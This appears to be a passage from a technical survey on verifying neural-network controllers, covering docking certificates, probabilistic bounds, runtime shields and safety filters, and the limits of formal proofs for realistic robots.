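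### Filtering and composition

On the docking task, the basic loop succeeded in only one of 25 trials, on the smallest starting square. Mandal and colleagues ran five trials for each of five starting squares, with a 12-hour limit per trial.

The first improvement, filtering, sets V by a simple rule on goal and unsafe states and uses the network only for the states in between, which leaves less for the network to learn and the solver to check. With V set to 1.2 on unsafe states and α just above 1, the unsafe condition holds automatically. Setting V to −10 in the goal makes the decrease condition easy to meet for the last step before docking.

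Composition divides the task into stages. The innermost certificate covers starting states close to the chief. The next one covers a larger square, and its goal is any state that the inner certificate covers. Each stage has its own controller, and a rule switches to the next controller inwards when the deputy enters that controller's region. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so the deputy eventually docks.

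The table shows how many of the five trials succeeded. For composition it counts the trials of the outermost stage.

| Starting positions on each axis | Basic | Filtered | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 1 | 5 | – |
| Within 2 m | 0 | 5 | – |
| Within 3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Within 4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Within 5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Within 11 m | – | – | 5 |

The largest proof has five stages, for starts within 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 m. The quickest run took 20,641 seconds (5.7 hours), and the average was 27,860 seconds (7.7 hours). These figures include only the fastest of the five trials at each earlier stage, so the whole experiment used much more computation.

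### What the docking proofs cover

The five-stage proof covers every start in which the deputy is at rest and within 11 m of the chief on each axis. From any such start, the deputy reaches the 0.7 m docking square, obeys the speed limit at every step, and stays within 12 m of the chief on each axis. Because Marabou cannot handle the square roots in the speed rule, Mandal and colleagues replaced them with conservative piecewise linear bounds, so the proof also holds for the original rule.

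The proof does not cover the moments between steps, but this hardly matters with one-second steps. Thrust is constant during a step, so the speed is highest at its start or end, apart from a tiny orbital effect. At 0.2 m/s, the limit changes by only about 0.0004 m/s during a step.

In a separate study, Mandal and colleagues used k-induction to work towards a proof of docking alone. They looked for a quantity that always shrinks. The deputy sometimes moves away from the chief before approaching it, so distance alone would not work. They therefore proved that from any state in a given region, after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. To keep the query linear, they measured both by adding the absolute values along the two axes (for positions, the Manhattan distance).

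The region covered positions within 25 m of the chief and velocities within 0.2 m/s of zero along each axis. It was split into 71 parts, and the property was proved for all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The median part took 1.8 seconds and the slowest took 4,296 seconds (about 72 minutes). Parts near the chief were the hardest to verify.

This property means that the deputy cannot move away forever, since its speed cannot keep falling, but it does not imply docking. A weight swinging on a string in an ellipse around its resting point has much the same property, because its distance from that point falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out, yet it never reaches the point. The missing step is to prove that a deputy that has begun to approach keeps getting closer. Mandal and colleagues state this step but leave its proof to future work. A proof of docking also needs the property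 to hold in every state the deputy visits, and they did not show that the deputy stays inside the region they checked.

They also tried three forms of reachability analysis on the same task, and all of them failed:

- Forward analysis computes the reachable set a fixed number of steps at a time. They could not find a sequence of sets that ended entirely inside the goal.
- Backward analysis, which works from the goal towards the starting states, found sets that were too small at each step.
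- Grid analysis divides the states into cells and records which cells can follow which. Docking follows if no path through the cells loops or leaves the grid. But every cell had a path that left the grid, and there were loops however finely they divided it.

The grid failed because a path can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another, even if no real trace connects the two. In one such path, the deputy approaches for three steps, reverses velocity within a cell near the chief, and drifts out past 8 m. Certificates avoid this because the decrease condition compares each state with its own successor.

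### Changes that made the proofs possible

The controllers in both studies are much simpler than the benchmark's original one. The k-induction study describes these changes as "design for verification", and an appendix to the certificate study lists the same ones:

| | Original benchmark | Both studies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance in initial training | Up to 150 m | Up to 5 m |
| Hidden layers | 2 × 256 units | 2 × 20 units |
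| Type of unit | tanh | ReLU |
| Inputs | Position, velocity, speed, speed limit | Position, velocity |
| Distance in the reward | Straight-line | Manhattan |

The smaller layers reduce the number of weights between them from 65,536 to 400. ReLU units make the network piecewise linear, as Marabou requires. The speed and the speed limit are nonlinear functions of the state, so using them as inputs would have complicated every query. The new reward encourages direct approaches instead of the spirals that the original controller often flew.

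Mandal and colleagues first tried k-induction on the original network. The queries took a long time, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every k they tried. The property was false in those regions, so a better solver would not have helped.

The proofs cover only a deputy that starts at rest inside a square 22 m on each side, which has less than 1% of the area of a circle with a radius of 150 m. The 256-unit controller from the previous section, which starts at least 70 m away and already moving, remains unproved. The proofs show that a learned controller can obey the speed rule on every modelled trace and still dock, but the researchers had to choose the network, its inputs, the reward and the region with the proof in mind.

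### Certificates for random dynamics

If the plant is random, V cannot usually fall on every possible step, but it may fall on average. Suppose V is never negative, is at most β on starting states and at least α on unsafe ones, and satisfies

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x)

in every state that is not unsafe. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value a supermartingale. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most

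β/α

To see why, suppose each trace stops at its first unsafe state. The average of V over all traces never rises above β. If a fraction p of traces have stopped at an unsafe state, those traces contribute at least pα to the average, so pα ≤ β.

For example, let each step multiply x by 0.5 with probability 0.6 and by 1.5 with probability 0.4, again with starting states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2. The expected size of x falls by 10% per step, so V = |x| is a valid certificate and bounds the risk at 1/2. The function V = |x|¹·⁷⁵ also falls on average and gives a tighter bound of 1/2¹·⁷⁵, or about 30%. The true risk from x = 1 is at least 16%, because two increases in a row bring x to 2.25. Since that trace is unsafe, no certificate can prove that every trace is safe.

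The bound covers all time, whereas under the per-step limits discussed earlier, risk adds up over a long mission. With persistent disturbances, however, near the target V often cannot fall on average. If its expected value can rise by up to c per step, the same argument bounds the risk over T steps by (β + cT)/α. With α = 1, β = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁶, the risk over a 400-step docking flight is at most 0.14%. Over the 36 million steps of the controller in the earlier example, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless.

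*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies related conditions to learned certificates. It uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to check that the certificates meet these conditions, and verifies a larger region than an older method that searches for polynomial certificates. High-dimensional systems remain hard because generating the training data and checking the result both take much more computation.

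### The size of verified certificates in 2025 and 2026

Cost also rises steeply with the number of state variables when the plant is deterministic. Li and colleagues trained neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems, and checked them with an extended version of α,β-CROWN:

| System | State variables | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other simple systems | 2 | Traces reach a small region around the target | 3–4 s |
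| Cart that balances a pole | 4 | The same | 76,443 s (21 hours) |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Traces stay inside a set | 209,504 s (58 hours) |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Nothing | – |

For the planar quadrotor, the check covered only a thin shell around the set, which shows that traces cannot leave the set but not that they settle at the target. For the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated traces all converged, but searches kept finding states that violated the conditions. On the two-variable systems, the method was about 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, which returned no answer for the cart.

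The proof excludes a small region around the target because a trained V is rarely exactly zero there. Since that region is a set of the form {V ≤ c}, the proof shows that traces enter it and stay there.

Much of the difficulty comes from bounding products. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is the gradient of the certificate network multiplied by the plant's rates of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. For two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on ab are 0 and a + b − 1. At a = b = 0.5, both bounds are 0, while the product is 0.25. Vertovec and colleagues use bounds of this type and, where they are too loose, divide the state space into smaller pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses limits on the network's higher derivatives, which make each step slightly slower but rule out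 more of the search space.

The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP, described earlier, avoids some of this difficulty. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, and each query covers a random ring of states between two values of V. The results therefore apply to the imitation, and a proof about the real equations would also need a bound on the imitation's error.

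In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared several ways of finding certificates, with a limit of 40 minutes per system. Together, five existing methods, most based on neural networks, could run on 51 of the test systems. At least one method found a certificate for 19 systems by its own standards, but certificates for only 11 of the 19 passed when Cao and colleagues checked the exact conditions. Four of the other eight relied on an inconclusive type of answer from dReal that shows only that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution. The remaining four, all from one method, failed a stricter recheck.

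LLM2Cert, in which a language model proposes formulas and a solver or Lean checks them, succeeded on 40 of the 51 systems. On the full set of 105 systems it verified 81, including 8 of 14 newly constructed high-dimensional ones. Solvers alone could confirm 59 of those 81 certificates. The other 22 all involved non-polynomial functions and needed Lean. Part of the advantage comes from using short formulas as certificates, because they are much easier to check than networks. The controllers in these tests are also formulas, so the results do not show that the method would work for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

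## Shields that block unsafe actions at run time

The proofs in the last three sections all had to cover the learned network, and the docking proofs that succeeded were for controllers with only 40 hidden units. With a shield, the network only proposes actions. At every step, the shield checks the proposed action against a model of the plant and blocks it if it could lead to a violation. The guarantee then depends on the shield and the model rather than the network, so the network can be any size and can change during training.

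### From a specification to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield as follows:

1. Write a coarse, finite model of the plant, called an abstraction. It needs only the features that matter for safety, but it must allow everything the real plant can do.
2. Translate the safety formula into an automaton that enters an error state when a trace violates the formula.
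3. Combine the two into a game. Each position pairs a state of the abstraction with a state of the automaton. In every round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
4. Compute the winning region, which contains every position from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
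5. In each position, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another winning position.

The positions outside the winning region are the violations and the irrecoverable states from an earlier section.

For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall, with d free cells in between. At each step the controller changes the speed v by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves v cells. It crashes if it has to move further than the free cells allow. Under full braking the car still travels

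(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells, so a state is recoverable if d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. At d = 3 and v = 2 the shield compares the three actions:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 2 | 0 | Allowed |
| Hold speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| Accelerate | 3 | 0 | 3 | Blocked |

Accelerating would bring the car right up to the wall with a speed of 3. It would not crash in this step, but it would need three more cells to stop, even under full braking.

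A program can find the winning region without a formula by working backwards from the crashes. The first round marks every state in which all actions crash at once. Each later round marks the states in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state. With a top speed of 5, the smallest distance that remains unmarked at each speed grows like this:

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
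|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A fifth round changes nothing, so the computation stops. The last column agrees with the formula. If the environment also has choices, a round marks a state when, for every action, the environment can move to a marked state. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Communications of the ACM, the computation time grows linearly with the size of the game.

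The same method handles rules that refer to several steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with an inflow valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before the controller may close it again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states and leaves out the energy use of the tank's heater, which the learner has to discover and minimise for itself.

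Every winning position has at least one allowed action, and that action leads to another winning position. A shield that starts inside the winning region therefore always has an action it can allow. If the starting state is outside the region, no shield exists, and the designer has to relax the requirement or improve the plant.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must block to guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction. For each blocked action, they construct one such environment in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the controller does afterwards. The shield may still block actions that are safe in the real plant, and it usually blocks more actions when the abstraction is coarser.

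### Lists, corrections and learning

A preemptive shield (or pre-shield) gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield (or post-shield) lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. At d = 3 and v = 2, a preemptive shield would offer "brake" and "hold speed", while a post-posed shield would substitute one of these two only if the learner chose to accelerate.

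With the list, the learner makes the final choice, but its algorithm has to accept a set of actions that can change at every step. Versions of PPO and some other algorithms can do this. A post-posed shield works with any controller, including an already trained network, without retraining. The controller can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Neither kind of shield prevents a learning algorithm from converging if the shield stays the same over time and chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule, and if the learner observes the shield's state as well as the plant's. The learner doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the plant's state determines it. Under these conditions, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are pairs of a plant state and a shield state. An algorithm that converges on all such processes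 therefore converges on this one, to the best policy that the shield allows. This argument applies to simple algorithms that store a value for each state and action. It doesn't establish convergence for algorithms such as PPO with neural networks, which generally have no such guarantee even without a shield.

When a shield replaces an action, the learner needs a rule for crediting the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the rejected action or giving it the reward that its replacement earned. Under both rules, the trained controller may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, but this does not suit every algorithm. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, PPO agents trained this way to balance a pendulum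 scored an average of 307 out of 1,000 without the shield, while agents trained in other ways scored about 988. A likely reason is that PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on small tasks. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit regions in a fixed order without hitting walls, colliding with a moving opponent, or staying too long on a bomb. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, and only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. Without a shield, a simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface and did not change the score.

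In one grid world, the only learner that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones. The penalties appear to have distorted the task, and they were unnecessary for safety because the shield was always on.

The survey reports a similar result for a drone that delivers packages while avoiding a second drone. The shield assumed that the second drone was always trying to collide. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never violated the rule, and it converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner needed. The shield handled avoiding the other drone, which was the hard part of the task.

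### Filters for continuous systems

Engineers call shield-like filters for continuous systems run-time assurance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* distinguishes two kinds. A simplex filter switches to a trusted backup controller when the proposed action would take the system out of a safe set. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the system in the set. If the learner proposes accelerating at d = 3 and v = 2, a simplex filter with full braking as its backup would brake, while a filter that makes the smallest change would hold the speed.

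Engineers can write down the safe set explicitly in advance or leave it implicit. An implicit filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller, and allows the action if the simulated run stays safe. Engineers then don't need a formula for the set, but the filter has to run a simulation at every step.

The docking speed limit shows how a barrier-function filter works. Let h be the margin μ defined earlier, the speed limit minus the deputy's speed. The filter requires that the margin shrink no faster than in proportion to what is left of it:

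rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some constant α that the engineer chooses. When h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the deputy flies straight at the chief along the y axis at speed v, with thrust F towards the chief, the limit falls at a rate of 2nv and the condition becomes

F ≤ m(αh − 2nv)

At a distance of 20 m, the speed limit is 0.241 m/s. With α = 0.1 per second, a speed of 0.24 m/s leaves a margin of about 0.001 m/s, and the filter requires a braking thrust of at least 0.005 N. At 0.15 m/s, it allows up to 0.106 N of thrust towards the chief.

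That second restriction is over-cautious, because a thrust of 0.5 N for one second would raise the speed only to 0.192 m/s, well within the limit, and the deputy could still brake afterwards. Setting α to 1 would remove the restriction. Much larger values would be unsafe when the thrusters hold each command for a second, because the deputy could use up the margin before the next decision. The shape of h can also make a shield over-cautious. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires barrier functions to be affine (linear plus a constant). Such functions are easy to compute but have to exclude many safe states.

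A filter also needs a guarantee that a safe action always exists. Taken literally, the ablation study's definition of the safe set does not provide one, because it requires only that some action lead to a state without a violation. The braking car meets this condition at d = 3 and v = 4, since braking moves it three cells and leaves it just short of the wall, but it crashes in the next step whatever it does. The definition should also require the next state to be in the safe set, as the definition of the winning region does. This omission matters little in the docking task, because on a normal approach the thrusters can always keep the deputy within its speed limit.

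Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply barrier functions to tasks with deadlines, such as visiting a moving charging station every 90 steps. Their barrier is the time left minus the time needed in the worst case. Suppose the deadline is in 60 seconds and the station is 30 m away and can move off at up to 0.2 m/s. The vehicle can travel at 1 m/s or more despite any disturbance. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 m, which takes at most 42 seconds and leaves a margin of 18 seconds. The learner can explore while there is margin left, and the filter steers the vehicle to the station as the margin runs out.

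During training, 99.56% of episodes met this requirement. On a harder task with two randomly moving targets and a charger, 95.2% did. Most of the failures were late arrivals, which were possible because the filter includes a slack variable that relaxes the barrier condition when the vehicle's speed limit makes it impossible to meet. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the lateness that is proportional to the slack, but the theorem does not limit the slack in advance. The method therefore does not enforce a hard constraint, although 44 failures in 10,000 episodes may be acceptable for recharging. Their vehicle can also change its velocity instantly in any direction, which makes deadlines much easier to plan for than they would be for the deputy.

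### Docking with and without the filter

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* trained 880 agents on docking in two and three dimensions and on the pendulum, with ten random seeds for each set-up. A flight succeeded if the deputy came within 20 m of the chief at no more than 0.2 m/s. After training, each agent flew 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table shows averages for PPO agents in two dimensions, with an explicit simplex filter:

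| Training | Success with filter | Success without | Interventions per flight with filter | Violations per flight without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The agents in the third row did not need the filter to succeed, but without it they committed about 155 violations in an average flight of 230 steps. They had learned to fly too fast and rely on the filter to enforce the speed limit. A penalty of 0.001 per filter intervention almost eliminated this habit.

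Agents' dependence on an implicit simplex filter also lowered their success rate without it. Agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 92% of flights with the filter and 34% without it. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% with the filter and 46% without it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did about equally well with the filter (89%) and without it (92%). Results varied a lot between random seeds, so whether an agent becomes dependent is partly chance.

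The study concludes that a penalty without a filter trains agents most effectively, and that a filter with a penalty is best when training itself has to be safe. It judges agents by how they perform without the filter. This is the wrong test for a hard constraint, because both kinds of penalised agent still averaged about one violation per flight. An engineer who needs the speed rule to hold on every trace has to keep the filter on, and then a controller that depends on the filter is a problem mainly if the filter fails or slows the approach.

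Agents with barrier-function filters first succeeded earlier, but those with simplex filters reached higher returns with less training. A simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied experience. In three dimensions, agents with an implicit barrier-function filter did not improve at all.

### Shields that accept some risk

A shield designed for the worst case can block almost every action. Suppose the road in the braking example is icy, and the brakes may fail in any step, leaving the speed unchanged. In the worst case they fail every time, so a moving car is never guaranteed to stop, and the shield allows the car only to stand still. Yet if each braking attempt fails with a probability of 1%, a car with a speed of 1 and three free cells hits the wall only after four failures in a row, which has a probability of one in 100 million.

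Probabilistic shields block an action only if it carries too much risk. The version in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the safest possible behaviour after that action. In one demonstration, a drone flew among buildings, and in each cell there was a 5% chance that the wind would push it aside. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with limits of 0%, 3% and 5%. With a limit of 0%, the drone learned to fly around a building. With 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster than without a shield and earned a higher reward than with the strictest shield.

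However, these limits apply to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over a flight. With a 10% limit, the shield allows another action with a 10% risk after each one that does no harm, and four such actions carry a total risk of 34%. The survey accepts this weakness because the alternative is to block actions based on earlier risks that did no harm.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a plant in which no shield both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the limit is 50% and a run enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a dangerous one that leads to a violation. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room has a 50% risk and is therefore safe, while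 a policy that takes it in both has a 100% risk. When a run enters one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. Allowing the dangerous action in both rooms lets the unsafe policy through, but blocking it in either room interferes with a safe policy that takes it only there.

A shield can resolve this by making an assumption about the other room. In experiments, Heck and colleagues found that a shield that assumed the worst allowed no more than an ordinary strict shield, while one that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and did not guarantee that the risk stayed within the limit. Their compromise starts with only the safest actions and adds behaviour recorded in earlier runs, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In the example, it would allow the dangerous action in whichever room appears first in the records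 and block it in the other from then on. The shield may change only between runs, because a shield that changed during a run could approve the dangerous action in either room, and the risk would again be 100%. The method guarantees the limit and allows much more than the strict shield, but it can need very many records.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead require the controller to commit in advance to a level of risk for each possible next state. Their shield tracks a violation budget, the highest probability of a violation still allowed. With each action, the controller assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the example, it can assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. They prove, under mild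 assumptions, that the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the run so far and the proposed action.

Similar bookkeeping works for more complicated requirements. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) use a shield to enforce formulas of a probabilistic temporal logic in which one probability can appear inside another. One constraint requires at least a 90% probability that the run always stays in states from which the chance of avoiding danger forever is at least 60%. An operator might want to take over in any other state. *SC2* proves that an allowed action exists in every state the controller can reach. If the network proposes a disallowed choice, the program mixes it with a known safe choice until the result is allowed. The paper tests the method on four small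 tasks but reports only the rewards, without a comparison to other methods, so the evidence for the method's safety is the proof.

### Unknown probabilities and imperfect sensors

Like the proofs in earlier sections, these guarantees hold only for the plant as modelled. If the car's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the shield may let it drive into the wall. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller automatically wins the game once the plant does something the abstraction rules out, because the shield is required to be safe only in plants that fit the abstraction.

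*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial remedy for plants with unknown probabilities. The method estimates a range for each probability from recorded data and assumes the worst value in the range. For example, if the brakes failed in none of 1,000 recorded attempts, the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the shield would use 0.3% instead of zero. The ranges must be wider if many of them have to be right at once. More data narrow them, so the shield gradually allows more actions. In the experiments, these shields stayed within the safety limit, while an existing method that used single estimates sometimes broke it. The data have to come from earlier runs or a simulator, so the dangerous actions must already have been tried somewhere.

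Sensors add another kind of uncertainty. Suppose the car's distance reading can be wrong by one cell. At a reading of 3 and a speed of 2, the true distance may be only 2, and the car would then reach the wall at a speed of 2 if it held its speed. The shield has to block this action, which it allowed when the distance was known exactly. Here braking is safe at every distance that fits the reading, provided the car can still stop. In other tasks, no single action is safe in all the possible states. For instance, the car may have to swerve away from an obstacle that could be on either its left or its right. A shield must then plan over sets of possible states, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, finding policies under partial observation is hard or even undecidable, but shields that allow only some of the safe actions are possible in non-trivial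 examples.

### The size of the game

The number of states in a game grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable, planar docking has 100 million states, three-dimensional docking has a trillion, and a quadrotor with 12 variables has 10²⁴. According to the survey, current methods can handle billions of states. Planar docking is within that range, but coarse cells could cause the same kind of false paths as in the grid analysis by Mandal and colleagues.

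Leaving out features that do not affect safety greatly reduces the number of states. For the video game Pacman, *SC2* ignores the coins, each of which would double that number because it may or may not have been collected. Even without the coins, the largest maze has more than 100,000 states.

A shield can also analyse only the states that the system can reach soon. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that uses the time between two decisions to model the next few steps and compute the risk of each action, as does *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This method avoids a huge table and can cope with plants that change. But there is no limit on how long the calculation may take, so the method is unsuitable for systems that can't wait for an answer, such as a car approaching a wall.

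Looking only a few steps ahead can also miss irrecoverable states. In the table for the braking car, two rounds of the computation would accept a distance of 7 cells at a speed of 5, although the car needs 10, so the look-ahead has to cover the longest braking manoeuvre. Another group wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built shields with a limited look-ahead. According to Könighofer and colleagues, these shields produced the safest agents for those games at the time, but they do not guarantee safety beyond their horizon.

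*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the theory of shields is well developed but that few reinforcement-learning researchers use them, partly because someone has to write the model a shield needs. It provides software that adds shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments, and tools for building them in a popular family of grid worlds.

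## Whether verification can reach realistic controllers

A shield takes the network out of the proof, but someone still has to model the plant and trust the sensors. Network size is therefore only one of five measures of how realistic a verified controller is. The table sets the largest results from the earlier sections beside controllers that are in use or close to it:

| Measure | Proofs so far | Working controllers |
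|---|---|---|
| Network size | About 1,000 neurons in a control loop | 80 million to 7 billion parameters |
| State variables | 12 | 36 for a four-legged robot |
| Time horizon | 500 decisions step by step, unlimited with a certificate | 5.8 million decisions in an eight-hour shift |
| Input | A few numbers, or generated camera images for 0.15 seconds | Millions of pixel values per image |
| Plant model | Short equations, sometimes linear | Contact, friction, wear and other people |

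The network sizes come from Helix, which the company Figure described in February 2025. Helix controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two networks. One has 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene and the instructions 7 to 9 times a second. The other has 80 million parameters and updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure trained Helix to imitate human operators, without reinforcement learning, but the training method makes no difference to verifying the trained networks.

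The number of state variables can be a bigger obstacle to verification than the size of the network. The walking controller of a four-legged robot is often a plain network with a few hundred thousand weights, no more than some networks in the VNN-COMP benchmarks. But a robot with three motors per leg has 36 state variables: 12 joint angles, the position and orientation of the body, and the speeds of all these. Halving the range of each variable divides the state space into about 69 billion pieces. At one second per piece, a single computer would need about 2,200 years to check them all.

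For a proof to say something about a real machine, four premises have to be true:

1. The requirement is a formula over the states of a model.
2. The model allows everything that the real system can do.
3. The network is simple enough to analyse, or something simpler can replace it.
4. The proof covers every state in which the controller will operate.

If an engineer is 99% sure of each premise and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 96%. The 4% chance that at least one is false is far larger than the risk most safety requirements allow, so the premises deserve at least as much attention as the proof.

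### Requirements that depend on perception

For a car that sees through cameras, no formula defines which pixels show a pedestrian. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but these usually have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each image in the training data. A proof may then show that changing every pixel by up to 1% never changes the network's answer. When the car moves forward a metre, many pixels change by more than that, so the proof no longer covers the same pedestrian.

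One way around this is to write the rule in terms of positions instead of pixels, such as "the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is within stopping distance." This is a precise formula in any model that includes pedestrians' positions. The proof then relies on an assumption about the cameras and the detection network, for example that they detect every pedestrian within 60 m. Engineers can measure how often this assumption fails, but they cannot prove that it holds.

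The measurement needs care because errors in successive images are correlated. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. But a detector that misses someone in dark clothes in one image will probably miss them in the next. If one pedestrian in 10,000 stays undetected throughout the approach, the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 10,000, no matter how good the proof about its controller is.

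Specification languages are also too limited. Manganaris and colleagues found a few formalisms for random systems and a few for systems with incomplete observations, but none for systems that are both, such as a car that relies on cameras in traffic.

### Whether the model covers the real machine

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises the general objection that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that their guarantee covered bugs in the software, but not the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs removed all of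 that risk and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%, a valuable improvement but far from a guarantee of landing.

The usual reply is that a model can be inexact as long as the behaviors it allows include those of the real system. In the docking task, one thruster can brake about 70 times as hard as a normal approach from 100 m requires. A model could therefore let the thrusters deliver anything between 10% and 100% of the commanded force, and a safe controller would still exist. A safety proof for that model would cover worn valves and low fuel pressure without describing either.

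Some failures are too severe to include in the model. A thruster that sticks fully open takes a deputy at rest beside the chief past 0.2 m/s in 2.4 seconds. If the model includes this failure and the deputy can't shut the valve or counter the thrust, no controller can satisfy the rule. The engineer has to add a second valve or leave the failure out of the model, and then estimate how often it happens. The proof narrows the uncertainty about the real world to a few specific numbers, which still have to come from tests.

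Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, is more optimistic. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that physicists have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules backed by experiments. Another commenter objects that engineers' approximations are local to each application and often rest on measurements, and that engineers overbuild machines to suppress effects they cannot model. Overbuilding helps a controller, because a machine with plenty of spare thrust or braking can tolerate a model with wide error bounds, but it may not help with an effect that nobody thought of.

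Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a spacecraft with a camera and a robotic arm that had to grasp a piece of debris and pull it closer without a collision. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, covering, for example, the choice of grasping point and the force applied. They checked the system with proofs and runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults the researchers injected, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

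Monitors can also check the model itself during operation. If disturbances in the model change the deputy's velocity by at most 0.004 m/s per step, the computer can compare each predicted velocity with the measured one. If they differ by more than that, either the proof no longer applies or a sensor is wrong, and a backup controller can take over. The deputy then needs enough margin to stay safe until the backup has acted. Manganaris and colleagues report that monitors already work on real robot arms but give weaker guarantees than a proof. An arm can usually stop and wait for a person when its monitor raises an alarm, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

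### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Many verification tools accept only feedforward networks of modest depth with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. According to Manganaris and colleagues, leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models instead. A diffusion policy starts from a random action and improves it over several passes through the network. If it makes ten passes, a proof about one decision must account for ten copies of the network and the random start.

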